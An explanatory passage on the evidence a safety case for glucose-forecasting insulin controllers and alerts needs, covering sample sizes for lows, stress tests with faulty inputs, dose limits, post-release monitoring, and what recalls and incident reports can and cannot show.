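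The number of lows matters more than the number of readings. To show with 95% confidence that the forecaster predicts more than 180 mg/dL before fewer than 1% of lows, the developer needs about 300 independent lows with no such errors. At one low every two and a half days, that requires 750 days of records, or about 25 people for a month. Each subgroup needs a similar number of lows, and more if any errors occur.

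For someone with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, an extra unit of insulin should lower a 60-minute forecast by about 9 mg/dL. This is much smaller than the forecast's usual error, so comparing single forecasts with later readings would not reveal a mistake in the predicted effect of insulin. The developer should instead raise the planned dose in steps, as described earlier, for both basal insulin and boluses.

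The case also has to show how the controller accounts for the other 41 mg/dL of lowering, which comes after the forecast ends.

If the controller uses a 90% interval, the developer should check how often glucose falls inside it after meals, overnight, when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and during a sensor's first 12 hours. With 1,000 independent forecasts in one of these situations, the margin of error on that percentage is about 2 percentage points.

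The developer should test the system with bad inputs: missing readings, a false low caused by pressure on the sensor, the rebound afterwards, wrong meal entries, and a sensor that constantly reads 60 mg/dL too high. For the sensor that reads too high, the test should measure how much harm the system can do before someone checks with a finger-stick.

A simple way to test whether a system's safety limits work independently of its forecaster is to replace the forecaster, in simulation, with one that always predicts 400 mg/dL. A safe system should still prevent severe hypoglycemia.

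A fixed 2-unit cap on extra insulin on board could fail this test, because the controller would keep dosing back up to the cap as earlier insulin acted. When the sensor reached 70 mg/dL and the pump stopped, 2 units could still be left to act, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. A limit that falls with glucose, like the formal rule in the section on dose limits, would be safer.

The developer should first test the old and new forecasters in closed loop on the same simulated people, with the same controller and limits. A clinical trial then has to show that the whole system works. The trial will probably be too small to measure precisely how often severe lows occur, so the earlier tests still matter even if the trial has no severe lows.

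After release, saved forecasts can reveal a problem sooner than injuries can. At a rate of 2 severe lows per 100 person-years, 10,000 users would have about 200 a year. Even with complete reporting, a 20% increase would take about six months to distinguish from chance. The same users produce nearly 3 million forecasts a day, so a general rise in error would be visible within days. The safety case should state how large a rise in error would lead the manufacturer to investigate or restore the old version.

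### Lighter demands on an alert

The safety case for an alert should show how many lows the alert catches in time, how many false alarms it gives and whether it works equally well for different groups. It also needs evidence of how people respond to the alert, which matters less when dosing is automatic. It does not have to show how glucose would respond to a different dose, and it can leave out insulin limits and closed-loop dosing tests.

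A wrong or missed alert can still do harm. Someone may eat sugar they don't need, or go to sleep because no alarm sounded. The required evidence should depend on the advice as well as the forecast. An app that tells a user to take a correction dose needs much of the safety case required for automated dosing, even though the user gives the insulin.

Automatic suspension falls between an alert and a full controller. FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for controllers that only pause and resume insulin, although they come under the same regulation as other controllers. Medtronic's version can suspend delivery for at most two hours at a time. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, one unnecessary suspension would raise glucose by no more than about 100 mg/dL. One false forecast cannot cause an overdose, but the developer has to test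 for repeated suspensions and ketoacidosis.

### Recalls and incident reports

Recent recalls of controllers and apps mostly concern ordinary software faults. In 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app because it could crash and restart repeatedly. The resulting repeated connections to the pump drained its battery, which could make the pump shut down earlier than the user expected. By mid-April that year, Tandem had reported 224 injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's recall notice.

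Two recalls described earlier, of Control-IQ+ in August 2025 and the Dexcom G7 app in April 2026, also involved software defects. None of the three recall notices cites an inaccurate forecasting model as the cause.

Incident reports are weak evidence that forecasts are safe, because they are poorly suited to finding forecast errors. Suppose a pump gives a correction at 1 a.m. and the user has a severe low at 3 a.m. The forecast may have been too high, but the sensor may also have been wrong, the correction factor may have been out of date, or the user may have exercised that evening. The report may contain only the injury and the pump's alarm history.

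The US logging rule requires a record of the pump command but not of the forecast behind it. A manufacturer may be able to reconstruct the forecast if it has the exact software version, settings and inputs, but other investigators usually cannot.

A forecast that is 70 mg/dL too high may be within the model's normal range of error, so nobody will report it as a malfunction. If the user notices their glucose falling and takes sugar, there may be no report at all. The reports that are filed rarely show how many people were using the same software without harm, so they cannot give a reliable rate of harm.

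Incident reports are better for finding faults with a clear pattern, such as unexpected doses after one update or with one type of sensor. To find out whether forecasts contribute to severe lows, a manufacturer would need to compare forecasts saved before those lows with forecasts from similar moments when no low followed.
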